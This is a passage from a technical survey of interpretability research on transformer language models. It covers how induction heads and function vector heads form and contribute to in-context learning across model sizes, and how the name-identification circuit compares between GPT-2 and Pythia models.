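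The step from one layer to two is therefore a critical scale in depth, and it has a mathematical explanation. Other tasks may have thresholds at greater depths. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes a version of the task that chains several lookups. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the ordinary answer is b, which followed the previous a. With two lookups, the model must go back from that b to the b before it and answer c, which followed it. According to Sanford and colleagues, if an unproved conjecture about parallel computation holds, transformers are limited in what they can do on such chains when their depth is small compared with the logarithm of the number of lookups.

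### The phase change in 34 models

Induction heads are one way models do in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt to predict better, with no change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning with an "in-context learning score", the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. Accuracy on few-shot prompts is a different measure, and it may depend more on other heads called function vector heads.

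Early in training, the models' loss was less than 0.15 nats lower on the 500th token than on the 50th (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Within a short stretch the gap grew to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. Before the change, the models typically gave the correct 500th token less than 1.16 times the probability they gave the correct 50th token, and afterward about 1.5 times. Induction heads appeared in the same stretch. The loss curve also had a bump there, the only place where it briefly steepened instead of flattening. Only the one-layer models showed none of these changes.

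The changes were in predictions that copying should affect. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues report that the change happens at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in every model with more than one layer, though they also give about 1 to 3 billion for their small models. The timing data are much coarser for the larger models. The small models have 200 snapshots each, evenly spaced through training. The six models in the series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters have 14 or 15 each, and the number of training steps doubles from one snapshot to the next. One snapshot falls at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later,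 so a shift in timing of less than a factor of two could go unnoticed.

Two things that appear together need not be cause and effect. Around this time, a model may learn more generally to use one layer's output in another, which could produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore used two interventions to test for causation.

They ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models. In those without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the difference, probably because the damaged model was worse at predicting without copying, so copying improved its predictions more. The results for small models with MLPs were less conclusive, since an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads in ways that removing one head at a time doesn't reveal. They ran no ablations on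 the larger series. The computation required grows as the 1.33 power of the parameter count, so a full set for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about ten thousand times as much as for the 13-million-parameter one.

The other intervention, the "smeared key", changed the architecture. It gives a head access to the previous token without help from an earlier layer, by mixing each position's key with the key before it:

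new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. If s is near 0, the key at 7 in the example encodes K, and a single layer can do the matching. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is strong evidence that access to the previous token is what one-layer models lack. It also shows that parameter count is the wrong measure of this threshold. The small models have 12 heads per layer and the change adds one parameter per head, so twelve extra parameters were enough to cross it.

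### Do large models use the same mechanism?

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence on whether induction heads account for some or most of a model's in-context learning.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

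To extend their findings from small models to large ones, they argue from continuity. Models of every size above one layer have the same phase change, similar token-loss differences before and after it, and induction heads that form at about the same time. If the mechanism changed at some size, they would expect at least one of these measurements to show it. They also raise the strongest objection to this argument, which is that larger models have more heads and could form other combinations of heads during the same phase change. Above some size, these might account for more of the in-context learning than induction heads do.

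The constant token-loss difference is also weaker evidence of continuity than it looks. Large models predict better than small ones throughout a text, but most of their advantage arises within the first ten tokens. Because the measure subtracts the loss at token 50, it removes most of that advantage. A new mechanism that worked early in the text would hardly affect it.

Some other measurements do change with size. In the small models without MLPs, induction heads form in the last layer. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most of them form in the first half of the network. Models with more than 16 layers also have a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its logit. Olsson and colleagues do not explain these heads, which may be a type of component that smaller models lack.

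The induction heads in the 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy exact text. One attends to the corresponding words when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another works on lists with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind as the current one, compared with about a quarter if its attention were spread evenly. Both heads also pass the test on random tokens.

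If these heads find something similar earlier in the text and copy what followed, they apply the ordinary induction algorithm to more abstract features, which would be a quantitative change. But the examples come from one model, so they do not show that smaller models lack such abilities. Nobody had reverse-engineered these heads, so it was also unclear whether they follow the same steps as ordinary induction heads.

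### Is the change sudden underneath?

An abrupt change in the loss can come from parts that each develop smoothly, if none of them is useful without the others. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which a network must learn three quantities and only their product affects the loss. In the simplest version, a, b and c are single numbers that should multiply to 1:

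loss = ½(1 − abc)².

Gradient descent changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, so they grow slowly at first. After 5 units of time, each has doubled to 0.2, and the loss has fallen from 0.499 to 0.492. By time 8.1, each is 0.5 and the loss is 0.38. After another 1.4 units, each is 0.9 and the loss is 0.04. If b and c are instead fixed at 1 from the start, a approaches 1 along a smooth curve, and the product abc reaches 0.73 after 1.2 units instead of 9.5.

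Singh and colleagues tested whether induction circuits work this way. They trained transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs on short sequences. Each sequence had two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third image that the model had to label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to read them from the context. The model first got stuck at about 50% accuracy, choosing between the two labels it had seen. Then its loss fell suddenly and its accuracy rose to 99.99%.

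The researchers then clamped parts of the circuit, holding them at ideal values from the start of training while the rest learned.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smoothly |
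| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

They concluded that the sudden drop comes from the interaction of three parts: passing on the previous token, matching, and copying. The model learned matching more slowly when the data had more kinds of character, and copying more slowly when it had more labels. Either change delayed the drop.

Several heads in the second layer became induction heads, and their contributions added up. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The network reached about 98% using either that induction head alone or all the others together. When trained with only one of these heads active, it still learned the task, but later. The extra heads therefore sped up learning without changing the method, which is a quantitative change.

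Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer with idealised data and weights that start at zero. They proved that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these directions mattered. They correspond to attending to the preceding item, matching it with the query, and outputting the label. When only these three could change, the circuit formed in almost the same way and slightly faster. The three always emerge in the same order. This gives one reason why width might not matter, though only in a model much simpler than a language model.

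The sudden formation of induction heads doesn't seem to require a sudden supply of special training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training examples did most to build induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, not clustered around the sudden change. When the researchers replaced influential examples in the window of change with influential examples from earlier or later stages, the replacements worked better than random examples, whichever stage they came from. Induction heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window.

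Some internal changes are sudden. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. During training, some of its heads begin to attend to grammatically related words. At "nests" in "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". This syntactic attention appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both jumps remained when the researchers used continuous metrics.

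Chen and colleagues tested whether the attention pattern caused the grammatical ability by adding a penalty to the loss that discouraged the pattern throughout training, and the ability failed to develop. But rewarding the pattern throughout training made the final model worse, and discouraging it for only the first 3,000 steps made the model better for a time. They attribute this to competition between syntactic attention and another useful strategy, which appears after about 6,000 steps if the penalty holds syntactic attention back. In this case, one large drop in the loss contains two changes, with the attention pattern forming before the grammatical ability. The experiments used a single 12-layer design, so they show the order of events within training but not how models of different sizes differ.

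In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for early internal signs of induction heads in ten training snapshots each of Pythia and two more recent models, OLMo and OLMoE, all with about a billion active parameters. One such measure was the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies. For the strongest induction head in Pythia, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens, before the head attended at all to the token it needed to copy. By 6.3 billion tokens, it attended to that token strongly. However, the ratio rises for many kinds of specialised head, so a rise alone cannot show that an induction head will form.

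### Does model size affect when they form?

Induction heads formed within about the first 2% of training in all three of Xu's models, but the heads that performed induction did not always stay the same. Of all the heads in the first set to pass the test and the set at the end of training, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end, while OLMo gained heads and lost none. A similar turnover occurred among Pythia's successor heads.

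The best evidence on timing comes from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), who compared 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 29 of these themselves, with different batch sizes (the number of text chunks in each update) and context sizes (the number of tokens in each chunk). The rest were six Pythia models. For each one they found the point where attention to the correct token began its steep rise. A simple formula predicts it:

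N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38,

where N is the number of training tokens, B the batch size, C the context size, and T a constant of about 570,000. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. With Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, it gives about 46 million. The choice of training settings can thus move the change by a factor of 18 in a model of the same size.

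Model size itself had no detectable effect on when induction heads began to form. When Aoyama and colleagues included it in the regression, its exponent was −0.003 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.125). The interval rules out a large effect but not a small one, since a model ten times as large could need anywhere from 26% fewer to 33% more updates to reach that point.

The formula may not carry over to every training set-up. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, in contexts of 8,192 tokens. For these settings the formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but the observed change came between 1 and 3 billion. Their contexts were longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues used, and their learning rate rose slowly over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the heads. The effect of context length also depends on the task. In language training,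 a longer context means more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from, and the heads form after fewer updates. In the simplified task of Muşat and colleagues, a longer context mostly adds distractors, and the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length.

Aoyama and colleagues did find a sharp threshold in the training data. They trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it the second time. Induction heads never formed when the same token followed only 10% of the time, however often tokens recurred, but they did form when it followed at least 30% of the time, even if only one token in ten was such a recurrence. They also failed to form when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter.

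Induction heads appear abruptly during training, but there is no evidence of a critical model size beyond the step from one layer to two. They form at every size tested with enough depth, and the timing depends far more on the training settings than on the number of parameters. The evidence for this is strongest up to 7 billion parameters. At 13 billion it depends on Olsson and colleagues' widely spaced training snapshots, and no larger models were tested in these experiments.

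## Learning from examples in the prompt

Induction heads are present at every tested size, but that doesn't establish how much a large model depends on them. The answer varies with what one means by in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues used the score now often called the token-loss difference, but most researchers mean few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers when the prompt contains a few worked examples. If the prompt is "Norway: Oslo, Peru: Lima, Egypt:", a model can't copy the right answer, Cairo, because it doesn't appear in the prompt. Few-shot accuracy first drew attention to in-context learning because it rose so much with model size in GPT-3.

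### A vector that stands for a task

In 2023, two groups found that a model can compress the examples in a prompt into a single vector. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the residual stream at the last arrow, partway up the network. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one, which contained nothing about corn. The model kept roughly 80–90% of its ordinary few-shot accuracy, averaged over 18 tasks. Without the saved vector, it reached only 10–20%. This held in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters.

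In another test, the examples showed one task and the inserted vector came from a different one. The model's output mostly matched the vector's task. With examples of "give the next letter" and a vector for "write it as a capital", the model produced the capital 77% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, worked out which attention heads supply such a vector. For each task, they ran the model on prompts that it answered correctly and averaged every head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that Norway might go with Lima and the prompt no longer revealed the task. On the shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average for the task and measured how much this helped:

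score(head) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head set to its task average) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt).

If the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 10% on the shuffled prompt and 16% after the replacement, the head scores 0.06. The head's function vector score is the average of this quantity over many prompts and tasks. The heads with the highest scores are function vector heads, and the function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs on it:

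v(task) = Σ (average output of head a on the task), summed over the top-scoring heads a.

Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the network. They tested it on six tasks, using only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

| Model | Parameters | Heads in the sum | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with no examples, vector added |
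|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 10 | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 50 | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 100 | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The models come from different families, so the better result for Llama 2 isn't evidence that size improves the result. But the table shows that the mechanism exists across a wide range of model sizes, and that it involves about 2% of the heads in each model. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x", means', adding the vector for antonyms raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

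Adding the vector in the late layers had little effect, so Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than containing the answer. This algorithm differs from induction because the output of a function vector head encodes which task the examples demonstrate, and the rest of the network computes the answer.

More examples seem to strengthen this signal bit by bit. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate vector for each example in a prompt, mainly in Gemma-2-2b. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector for the whole prompt. When some examples fitted two possible tasks, the function vector heads attended more to the examples that fitted only one.

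### Comparing the two kinds of head across sizes

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They used 26 tasks to compute function vector scores and another 19 to measure few-shot accuracy, so they did not test the heads on the tasks they had used to select them. Every prompt had ten examples. They computed induction scores with the usual test on repeated random tokens, and in each model they classified the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads or function vector heads.

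In seven of the twelve models, no head was both an induction head and a function vector head, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But heads' induction and function vector scores are correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile of all heads for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

This correlation complicates ablation. Someone who removes the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that help to encode the task, and may blame the damage on the loss of copying. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads.

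| What they removed | Few-shot accuracy, 70 million parameters | Few-shot accuracy, above 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function vector heads | Effect similar to that of function vector heads | Falls little more than with random heads |
| Function vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Effect similar to that of induction heads | Falls substantially |

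The gap between the two rows widened as models grew. Removing induction heads had looked more harmful when they included heads that scored well on both tests, so much of their apparent importance came from those heads.

The results differed when measured by token-loss difference. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. Above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. This resolves much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, who had measured a different ability. Yin and Steinhardt take their few-shot results as evidence against strong versions of the universality hypothesis, which hold that a small model's mechanisms should carry over to a large one.

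Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations in three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design and found the same pattern. Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. The first model was an ordinary one. The second started with four layers and grew to the same depth as the first by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers during training. The third applied the same block of layers twice each time it ran.

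Removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary model when larger shares of the heads were removed. The grown model has as many parameters as the ordinary one, so the balance between the two mechanisms can change at a fixed size, depending on how the model got its layers.

### Is size the cause?

Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend with model size in the scores of function vector heads, though the scores should rise if larger models rely more on these heads because the heads become stronger. The highest scores were in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, and the 70-million Pythia and Llama 2 7B scored very low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that head width may matter. A head in the 1-billion Pythia works with vectors of 256 numbers, while heads in most models of similar size use 64 to 80. The 2.8-billion Pythia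 also has narrow heads, and it was the only model in which inserting function vectors failed to restore most of the few-shot accuracy. Head width is a design choice that doesn't grow steadily with the parameter count.

Llama 2's low scores are harder to explain, and Yin and Steinhardt can only suggest that a difference in architecture is responsible. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the mechanism is weak, because the score is measured by replacing one head at a time. If many heads share the job, each will look unimportant. Inserting the summed vector restored most of Llama 2 7B's accuracy, and it worked best in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Todd and colleagues tested.

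The exclusion rule may also have exaggerated the trend. It protects the top 2% of heads, which is one head in the smallest Pythia model (48 heads) and about twenty in each of the two largest (1,024 heads each). If the task signal in the smallest model depends on two or three heads, removing its induction heads could still remove part of that signal, and the two kinds of head would look equally important. Protecting a fixed number of heads, or using a cut-off based on the score itself, would be a useful check.

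Backup heads create the opposite problem, because they may mask the damage from an ablation in a large model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested copying on repeated blocks of random tokens. Removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated 4.7% of the gain from repetition in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, but up to 63.7% in other models. Induction heads do contribute to copying, so a small effect may just mean that other heads took over. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to a fifth of all heads, so backup heads are less likely to explain their result, though they can't be ruled out for few-shot tasks.

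In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, an open 66-billion-parameter model, on 14 language tasks. They ranked its 4,608 attention heads by an estimate of how sensitive the answers were to each one, then removed them, starting with the least important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. The important heads tended to have higher induction scores, and Bansal and colleagues concluded that induction heads can support sophisticated in-context learning.

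But nobody had described function vectors when the study was done, so it couldn't control for them. Given the correlation that Yin and Steinhardt found, one would expect important heads to score well on induction even if function vector heads were mainly responsible for learning from examples. The share of removable heads is also less striking given that the remaining 30% is nearly 1,400 heads, more than the total in any of Yin and Steinhardt's models. And because the study examined only one model size, it can't show whether the balance between the two kinds of head changed as models grew to 66 billion parameters.

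### Do induction heads turn into function vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training snapshots of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared before function vector heads at every model size. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and function vector heads near step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell a little, while function vector scores climbed gradually until the end of training.

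Many heads had high induction scores early in training, which declined as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that a head first learns induction, the simpler procedure, and that this makes the more abstract one easier to learn. If so, a small or briefly trained model would remain at the earlier stage. They also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once. A head that takes on a new job would spread its attention more widely, so its induction score would fall even if it still copies. They think this explanation fits less well with the damage caused by removing function vector heads that have low induction scores.

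Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by discouraging copying throughout training. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the total. On repeated random tokens, this model's accuracy ended up 66% below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the induction test, compared with twelve in the ordinary model. That one head developed gradually.

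On 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, the model trained with little incentive to copy averaged 19.5% accuracy, about the same as the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, it did better than the ordinary model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. The two models began to learn these tasks at similar times, and function vector heads still formed and still mattered. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

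Few-shot learning therefore does not require a sudden burst of induction heads. The experiment is weaker evidence against a milder version of the conjecture, because some matching of earlier tokens remained, and a little may be enough for function vector heads to start forming. The experiment does support separating the two measures, since the ordinary model's token-loss difference did not jump suddenly on tokens that copying could not predict.

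The boundary between induction heads and function vector heads also depends on how one defines induction. The standard test uses random tokens, so it detects literal copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, and *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads" that resemble function vector heads. These symbolic heads sit in the middle layers and attend mostly to the last item of each example, and their outputs can be treated as function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt's finding that pure induction heads hardly matter above a billion parameters applies to heads that copy literally, so more abstract forms of matching might still be important.

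### When the examples contradict the labels

The best-known claim that larger models learn from examples in a different way is based on their behaviour. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with flipped labels, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They did not flip the correct answers for the test questions, so a model that follows the examples should score below 50%, while one that relies on the usual meaning of the words should score above it.

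Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels in the examples were flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it mostly followed the examples. PaLM, which had the same training data at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, got as low as 31%. Another test used the meaningless words "foo" and "bar" as labels. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, only the 540-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues called both abilities, following flipped labels and learning meaningless ones, emergent.

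The threshold doesn't depend on size alone, however. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters fell to chance on flipped labels but not below it, so it was classed as a small model. Extra training on instructions also removed the effect in PaLM, whose instruction-tuned versions all stayed at or above chance. Accuracy also measures only which label the model prefers, not how strongly, so the apparent jump could come from the metric, as in arithmetic.

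In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) measured how strong the preference is. They first traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences from examples. Heads in the middle layers record the class of each example sentence at its label, such as "complaint" at the label "bar". "Reader" heads in later layers then attend to labels whose recorded class matches that of the new sentence, and copy them. This is induction that matches classes instead of tokens. Other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, make the model less likely to output the most recent label, and some also reduce the influence of the label words' ordinary meanings.

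They then searched for these heads separately in four sizes of Qwen3, a newer family than Qwen2.5. At each size they compared how strongly the model preferred the label that the examples support when the labels had their ordinary meanings and when the labels were swapped. They measured this preference as a margin in nats, the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the supported label is than the other one. Half the sum of the two margins is the influence of the examples, and half the difference is the influence of word meaning.

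| Parameters | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, exchanged labels | Influence of examples | Influence of word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

When the labels are exchanged, the two influences cancel in the smallest model, so on average it favors neither label. At 8 billion parameters, the label that the examples support is almost three times as likely as the other. Both influences grow with each increase in model size, but the influence of the examples grows more. A score that counts only which label is more likely would change around the size where one influence overtakes the other, even though neither jumps.

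The circuit had the same parts at all four sizes. The total effect of the readers grew from 2.1 to 5.9 nats, and the effect of the brakes on word meaning grew from 1.7 to 4.0. The change was quantitative, at least for labelling sentences in one family of models, and within the upper half of the layers, where Gao and Gao searched. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is subtitled "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels", and the balance at 0.6 billion parameters suggests one reason, which is that the examples influence a small model, but not enough to flip its labels.

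A particular model can still lack a component. Gao and Gao found that OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters never developed reader heads during training and never learned the task. But Qwen3 had 70 reader heads with 0.6 billion parameters, so 1 billion is enough for a model to have them. Differences in how the two families were designed or trained must explain part of this result.

### A gradual shift between two mechanisms

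Induction heads and function vector heads carry out different algorithms, so a model that relies on one for few-shot tasks works differently from a model that relies equally on both. To that extent, Yin and Steinhardt found a qualitative change. But the change is in which algorithm the models rely on most, and the larger models did not have to acquire an algorithm that the smaller ones lacked. Inserting a function vector restored most of the few-shot accuracy even in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, although its individual heads had low scores.

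There is also no good evidence of a critical scale. The gap between the effects of the two kinds of head widened over a range of sizes. At around a billion parameters, the effect of removing induction heads became hard to distinguish from that of removing random heads, but the size at which this happens depends on the number of test questions and the choice of controls, as well as on the model. The results fit a gradual shift in the balance between two mechanisms, and training and architecture can also affect that balance.

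A threshold could still exist near the bottom of the range. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model had very low scores, which might mean that function vector heads are only starting to form at that size. Testing this would take several models between perhaps 10 and 160 million parameters, with repeated training runs at each size. Among larger models, the ablations with exclusion stop at 7 billion parameters, and the work on OPT-66B did not control for function vector heads.

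## The name-identification circuit across model sizes

Removing one type of head can't show how several types work together, so comparing whole procedures across model sizes requires a task whose circuit researchers have traced from input to output. The standard example is indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced its circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Tigges and colleagues later looked for the same circuit in Pythia models of several sizes.

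### How GPT-2 small finds the name

The sentence mentions John twice and Mary once, so a simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 generated sentences. Its attention heads carry out the rule in three steps.

First, the model detects the repetition. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, do the same job less directly, by attending to the word after the first "John". In this circuit, their output mainly points to the earlier position instead of raising the score of the word they attend to.

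S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry out the second step. At the last word, "to", they attend to the second "John", pick up the pointer and pass it on. Their output contains two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect.

Name-mover heads, also at "to", then attend to the names and copy them. The S-inhibition signal steers these heads away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary". Wang and colleagues checked that name-mover heads copy names in general. When they simulated a head attending only to one name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

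To find these links, the team worked backwards from the output with path patching. Path patching is activation patching restricted to the routes from one head to a chosen later component, so it tests the connection between them. The replacement activations came from sentences with three different, unrelated names.

If the circuit works by discarding repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

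The full circuit has 26 heads of seven types, and it keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. Removing all the main name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the circuit includes backup name movers. It also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. The list of heads is probably incomplete, because removing some carefully chosen sets of heads damaged the circuit far more than it damaged the whole model. In a brief look at GPT-2 medium, some of the heads with a direct effect on the output did not attend to the two names, which hinted at more complex behaviour in a larger model.

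### The same steps in larger Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues used all 154 snapshots of each Pythia model: the untrained network, ten from the first 512 training steps, and then one every thousand steps up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens. Besides name identification and the task about later years, they tested whether a model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name, and whether it makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". They searched for circuits at every snapshot in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

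All the models except the smallest ended training at about the same level on each task. Above a certain size, which depended on the task, larger models did not learn faster. On name identification, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

The components also appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Tigges and colleagues scored how strongly the heads in each circuit behaved like each type of component. Induction heads came early, as in other studies of Pythia, and name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, during or just before the rise in performance. Because all the models were trained on the same data, they took this shared timing as support for the quantization model, in which networks learn the most frequently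 useful skills first.

Like the successor heads, the name movers did not always keep their function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in the fifth layer became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. To check whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, the researchers measured how much of each step the expected types of head explained.

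| Step | Heads that should account for it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | Name movers and copy-suppression heads | All heads with a direct effect on the output |
| Steering the name movers | S-inhibition heads | All heads that influence the name movers |
| Detecting the repeated name | Induction and duplicate-token heads | All heads that influence the S-inhibition heads |

If ablating every head that can influence the name movers has a total effect of 2 on the logit difference, and the S-inhibition heads account for 1.4 of it, the score for that step is 70%. Tigges and colleagues calculated these scores at every snapshot after the circuit had formed in the 160-million-parameter model, and at about a third of those snapshots in the larger models. The scores stayed level throughout training, even when individual heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and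 above 70% for the first row. They were also high at every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so there was no sign that a different algorithm took over across this roughly 17-fold range.

These scores are a coarse test. A second method that carried a third of the effect at every size would leave them unchanged. The third score also combines induction heads and duplicate-token heads, which hides the main difference Tigges and colleagues found between sizes. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits do. This looks like a qualitative change in the components. But GPT-2 small has duplicate-token heads with only 124 million parameters, so size alone can't explain their absence. Both versions of the circuit also carry out the same step of the algorithm, finding the repeated name, though one matches it directly and the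 other uses an intermediate head.

Copy-suppression heads also affect the task differently in the two families. These heads lower the score of a word that already appears in the text and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small they lower the score of the right name. In Pythia they help, because both names are already likely when these heads act, and they lower the score of the wrong name, which appears more often.

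### Why larger models have larger circuits

Tigges and colleagues counted the heads and MLPs in each circuit and found that the number rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.9 for the task about years, 0.72 for name identification and for verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. They suggest that more heads share the same role in larger models, which would be a quantitative change.

The trend is weaker than it looks from these numbers. There are only six Pythia sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and with six points a correlation below about 0.81 is not significant at the usual 5% level. The averages also include early snapshots, when the models could not yet do the tasks, so a circuit found in them means little.

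The number of layers and heads may matter more than the number of parameters. Makou and colleagues reported the share of connections that their copying circuits kept in five Pythia models. Multiplying each share by the model's total number of connections gives the circuit's approximate size.

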